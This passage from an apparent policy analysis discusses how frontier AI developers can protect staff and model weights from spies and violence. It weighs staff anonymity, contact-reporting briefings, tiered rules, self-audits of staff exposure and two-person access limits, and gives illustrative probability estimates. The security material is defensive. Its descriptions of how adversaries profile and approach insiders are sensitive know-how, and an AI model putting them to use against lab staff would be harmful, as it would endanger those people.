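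| Contribution statements without infrastructure or security roles | The most precise public list of likely access holders | Less specific credit for those engineers | Older reports still show their roles |
| Collective authorship with later credit | Names of recent recruits | Juniors wait for credit, and readers have fewer people to question | Authors mention the paper elsewhere, or the late list is still accurate |
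| Ban on naming the employer | An easy start to listing the staff | Harm to careers, recruitment and accountability, and a legal risk | Former colleagues, universities and journalists know anyway |

The briefing is probably the best value. In the invented example of a developer with 3,000 staff, even a 2% chance of each approach being reported did more good than hiding three-quarters of the visible access holders. But if each of those 3,000 people reported two messages a month from real recruiters, the security team would have 72,000 reports a year to read. A briefing therefore has to describe more specific signs, such as a stranger who offers money for a short written report or asks to keep the conversation quiet.

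Vaguer job descriptions have fewer drawbacks than they first appear to, because a researcher can keep two versions. Her public profile can say "software engineer", while the CV she sends to an employer she has vetted describes the storage systems she built.

Delaying the announcement of a new hire can backfire if the delay is too short. If a company always waits three months, it might announce the news just when newcomers have gained access but don't yet know their colleagues well. It would be better to wait until the person has finished security training and knows how the company handles requests for access.

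Dropping sensitive roles from contribution statements is the strictest measure that seems worthwhile for a large developer as a general practice. The GPT-4 report listed 24 people under a heading for those who watched over training runs. The public needed almost none of that information, and the names could have gone under a broad heading such as "engineering". These people would still have been authors, and a manager could have confirmed their exact roles privately. The company controls the document, so this measure requires no rule about what employees may say. Collective authorship suits papers with very long author lists, if the company names someone to answer questions.

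A ban on staff naming their employer is hardest to justify at a large developer, where most of the people it restricts have no access to anything a spy wants. A start-up as small as Safe Superintelligence was in 2025 has a stronger case for a ban, but the same labour law would still apply.

### What official and expert guidance recommends

Most official guidance advises people to be careful about contacts rather than to withdraw from public view. Britain's Think Before You Link campaign, run by the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, teaches staff to recognise fake profiles, realise the threat they pose, report them to a security manager and remove them from their networks. It is mainly for government, business and academic staff whose work might interest a foreign state, a description that fits AI researchers well.

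American advice is similar. ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that the US Army has warned its personnel about fake recruiters who offer disproportionately high pay. ClearanceJobs adds that people should check a company's address and leadership before engaging with it, and that being careful "does not mean logging off". As a job board, it has a commercial interest in telling people to keep looking for work online.

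Lisenbee, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel writing in his own name, wants stricter rules. He suggests that the Defense Department consider banning current and former personnel from publishing their clearance status, while letting them disclose it in formal applications. He also wants counterintelligence training to cover professional networking sites, and he recommends warnings for people about to leave and periodic tests of whether staff fall for social engineering. The warnings would suit AI developers too.

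Lisenbee describes a message that offered him $200 to $300 an hour for a phone call about security products. Such an offer may be a spy's first approach, but legitimate research firms send almost identical ones, so the recipient can rarely tell from the text alone. He advises people to accept a connection request from a stranger only if a mutual contact introduces them and explains why.

One of his own examples shows the limits of that advice. An Air Force security specialist corresponded for five years with Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who later admitted working for Chinese intelligence. The specialist endorsed Yeo on LinkedIn in at least eight categories, which would have given anyone who trusted the specialist's judgement a reason to trust Yeo.

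Defence contractors, at least, regularly report suspicious contacts. Lisenbee cites more than 26,000 reports from US contractor sites in the 2022 financial year, about 71 a day. Only some of these involved social media. The total doesn't show how many approaches went unreported or whether any report stopped an operation.

Specialists in protecting model weights put more emphasis on limiting access. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* urges developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can reach them, and run programmes against insider threats. Hiding employees' names is not among its main recommendations. Nevo, who co-wrote the report, later proposed a national effort to protect AI systems from the most capable states. That proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists personnel security as one of five needs,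 alongside hardware, software, facilities and support across all of them. *Foundational Security Practices*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, also calls for programmes to detect insider threats.

In the boldest proposal, *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, Frazier (2025) asked on the legal website Lawfare whether the United States should physically protect leading AI experts much as it protects witnesses. He wrote shortly after Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and he cites research counting more than 100 nuclear scientists captured, threatened, injured or killed since 1944. He argues that a country can slow a rival's progress by removing a few people who are hard to replace.

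Frazier suggests several ways to protect AI experts. The government could help them move voluntarily to cities with a stronger police presence. It could also subsidise companies that improve their protection of staff. Or developers could tell the FBI and other agencies about planned foreign trips and worrying emails, if researchers trusted those agencies with the information. He acknowledges that this trust may be hard to earn, and mentions Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist whose government arrested him in 1940.

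Frazier estimates that witness protection costs a little more than $80,000 per person a year, and he expects it to cost more to protect people who refuse to become anonymous. At $80,000 each, protecting 60 people would cost about $4.8 million a year. A leading developer could afford this, which is an argument against asking taxpayers to fund it. The comparison with nuclear scientists is also loose, as Frazier admits, because they usually work for a state on weapons, while most AI experts work for private companies on products with many uses.

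The experts Frazier names are chief executives and famous founders. Losing them might do the most damage, but no programme could make them obscure. He also recognises that moving experts to the same few places might make them easier to find.

### Should access holders follow special rules?

The main argument for tiering, or setting stricter rules for people with more sensitive access, is that it burdens only the staff whose concealment would do some good. A recruiter or a policy researcher can stay fully public, while an engineer who administers the model weights accepts some restrictions and, ideally, gets extra pay for them. Tiering may also help a US employer in a dispute, because narrow rules are easier to defend under the Stericycle test.

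Some industries already set security requirements by level of access. RAND has examined seven US security compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons that AI developers could use. US nuclear power plants, for instance, screen workers before allowing them into protected areas without an escort, which doesn't require concealing who works there.

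The objection to special treatment is that it identifies the people it is meant to protect. A special car park, an unusual job title or a blank space in a contributor list could give away an access holder, just as a missing profile could. A company also needs an internal record of who belongs to which tier, and an intruder who stole it would have a better list of targets than any public source.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping visible measures, such as job titles and the format of contributor lists, the same for everyone and varying only the measures outsiders can't see. Some employees can then get longer briefings, stronger login checks, help with foreign travel or a direct line to the security team without outsiders noticing. The company can look up each employee's tier of protection in its access system, so it doesn't have to keep a separate file marked as sensitive.

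To protect staff from violence, AI developers should offer to remove everyone's home details from public sources and give further protection to those who face specific threats. They shouldn't base this protection on how much access an employee has, because someone who hates an AI company doesn't care whether the person he finds can copy its models. A spokesperson or safety researcher may attract more threats than an infrastructure engineer.

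### Checking what an outsider can see

A developer can test whether its rules work by running an exposure audit, in which it studies its own staff as an outsider would. The profiling system that Casoria and Romano built would suit this purpose because it combines evidence from several platforms into a profile in one stage and uses the profile to write messages that might persuade the person in a later one. An auditor needs only the profile. The system also records its own activity, so the company could check afterwards what it had collected.

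The useful result is how much more common a public sign of sensitive work is among access holders than among other staff. The imaginary developer could profile all 60 of its access holders and a random sample of 300 other employees for about $58, or 16 cents per person. If 5% of the sample had the sign, the true share among other staff would probably be between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to show whether the sign helps identify access holders. The company could then show people their own results, suggest changes and repeat the test a few months later.

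An audit creates profiles that would be useful to a spy if stolen, so the company should delete each one once the employee has seen it and keep only the totals. The audit should also use only public information, since California generally bars employers from asking employees to reveal their personal social media. European employers must also justify the audit under data-protection law, and an employee's consent may not be enough, because people often find it hard to refuse their boss.

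### Making a known name less useful

A developer can also assume that adversaries will find its engineers, and limit what any one engineer can give them. It can keep the weights on a few systems, let staff run a model without being able to copy it, grant access for hours instead of months, and require two people to approve any transfer.

The invented developer shows how these limits work together. Suppose an adversary has stolen a complete list of access holders, so that hiding names no longer helps at all. It approaches everyone on the list, nobody reports it, and each person again has an independent 5% chance of cooperating. If one person is enough, the adversary's chance of success with n access holders is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If any two of them must cooperate, the chance is lower:

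1 − 0.95ⁿ − n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The last term is the probability that exactly one person cooperates, which is no longer sufficient.

| Access holders | One person is enough | Two must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 81% |
| 15 | 54% | 17% |

The two-person rule achieves little by itself when an adversary has 60 people to try, because the adversary will probably find two. Cutting the number of access holders to 15 helps more, and the two measures together reduce the adversary's chance of success from 95% to 17%. Neither measure requires taking anyone's name off a paper, and both also protect against an employee who decides to steal the weights on their own initiative.

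The 17% is optimistic in that two approvers who work together may believe the same lie, especially if one trusts a request because the other has signed it. The second approver should therefore check independently what the transfer is for and where it is going.

Limits on access have their own drawbacks. A training run that fails at 3 a.m. may stand idle until a second person wakes up, and researchers who study a model's inner workings may need more direct access than the limits allow. The limits are also technically difficult to implement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for resisting the most capable states, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. Such an attacker might bypass the approval system.

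Access limits also don't protect the training methods that researchers know by heart, or help someone whom a stranger follows home.

Each of the remaining 15 access holders would also become more valuable to a patient adversary, because so few people would have the same access. But a security team can get to know 15 people, warn each of them about new ways adversaries approach staff, and notice when one of them is in debt or unhappy. It could hardly do this for several thousand people.
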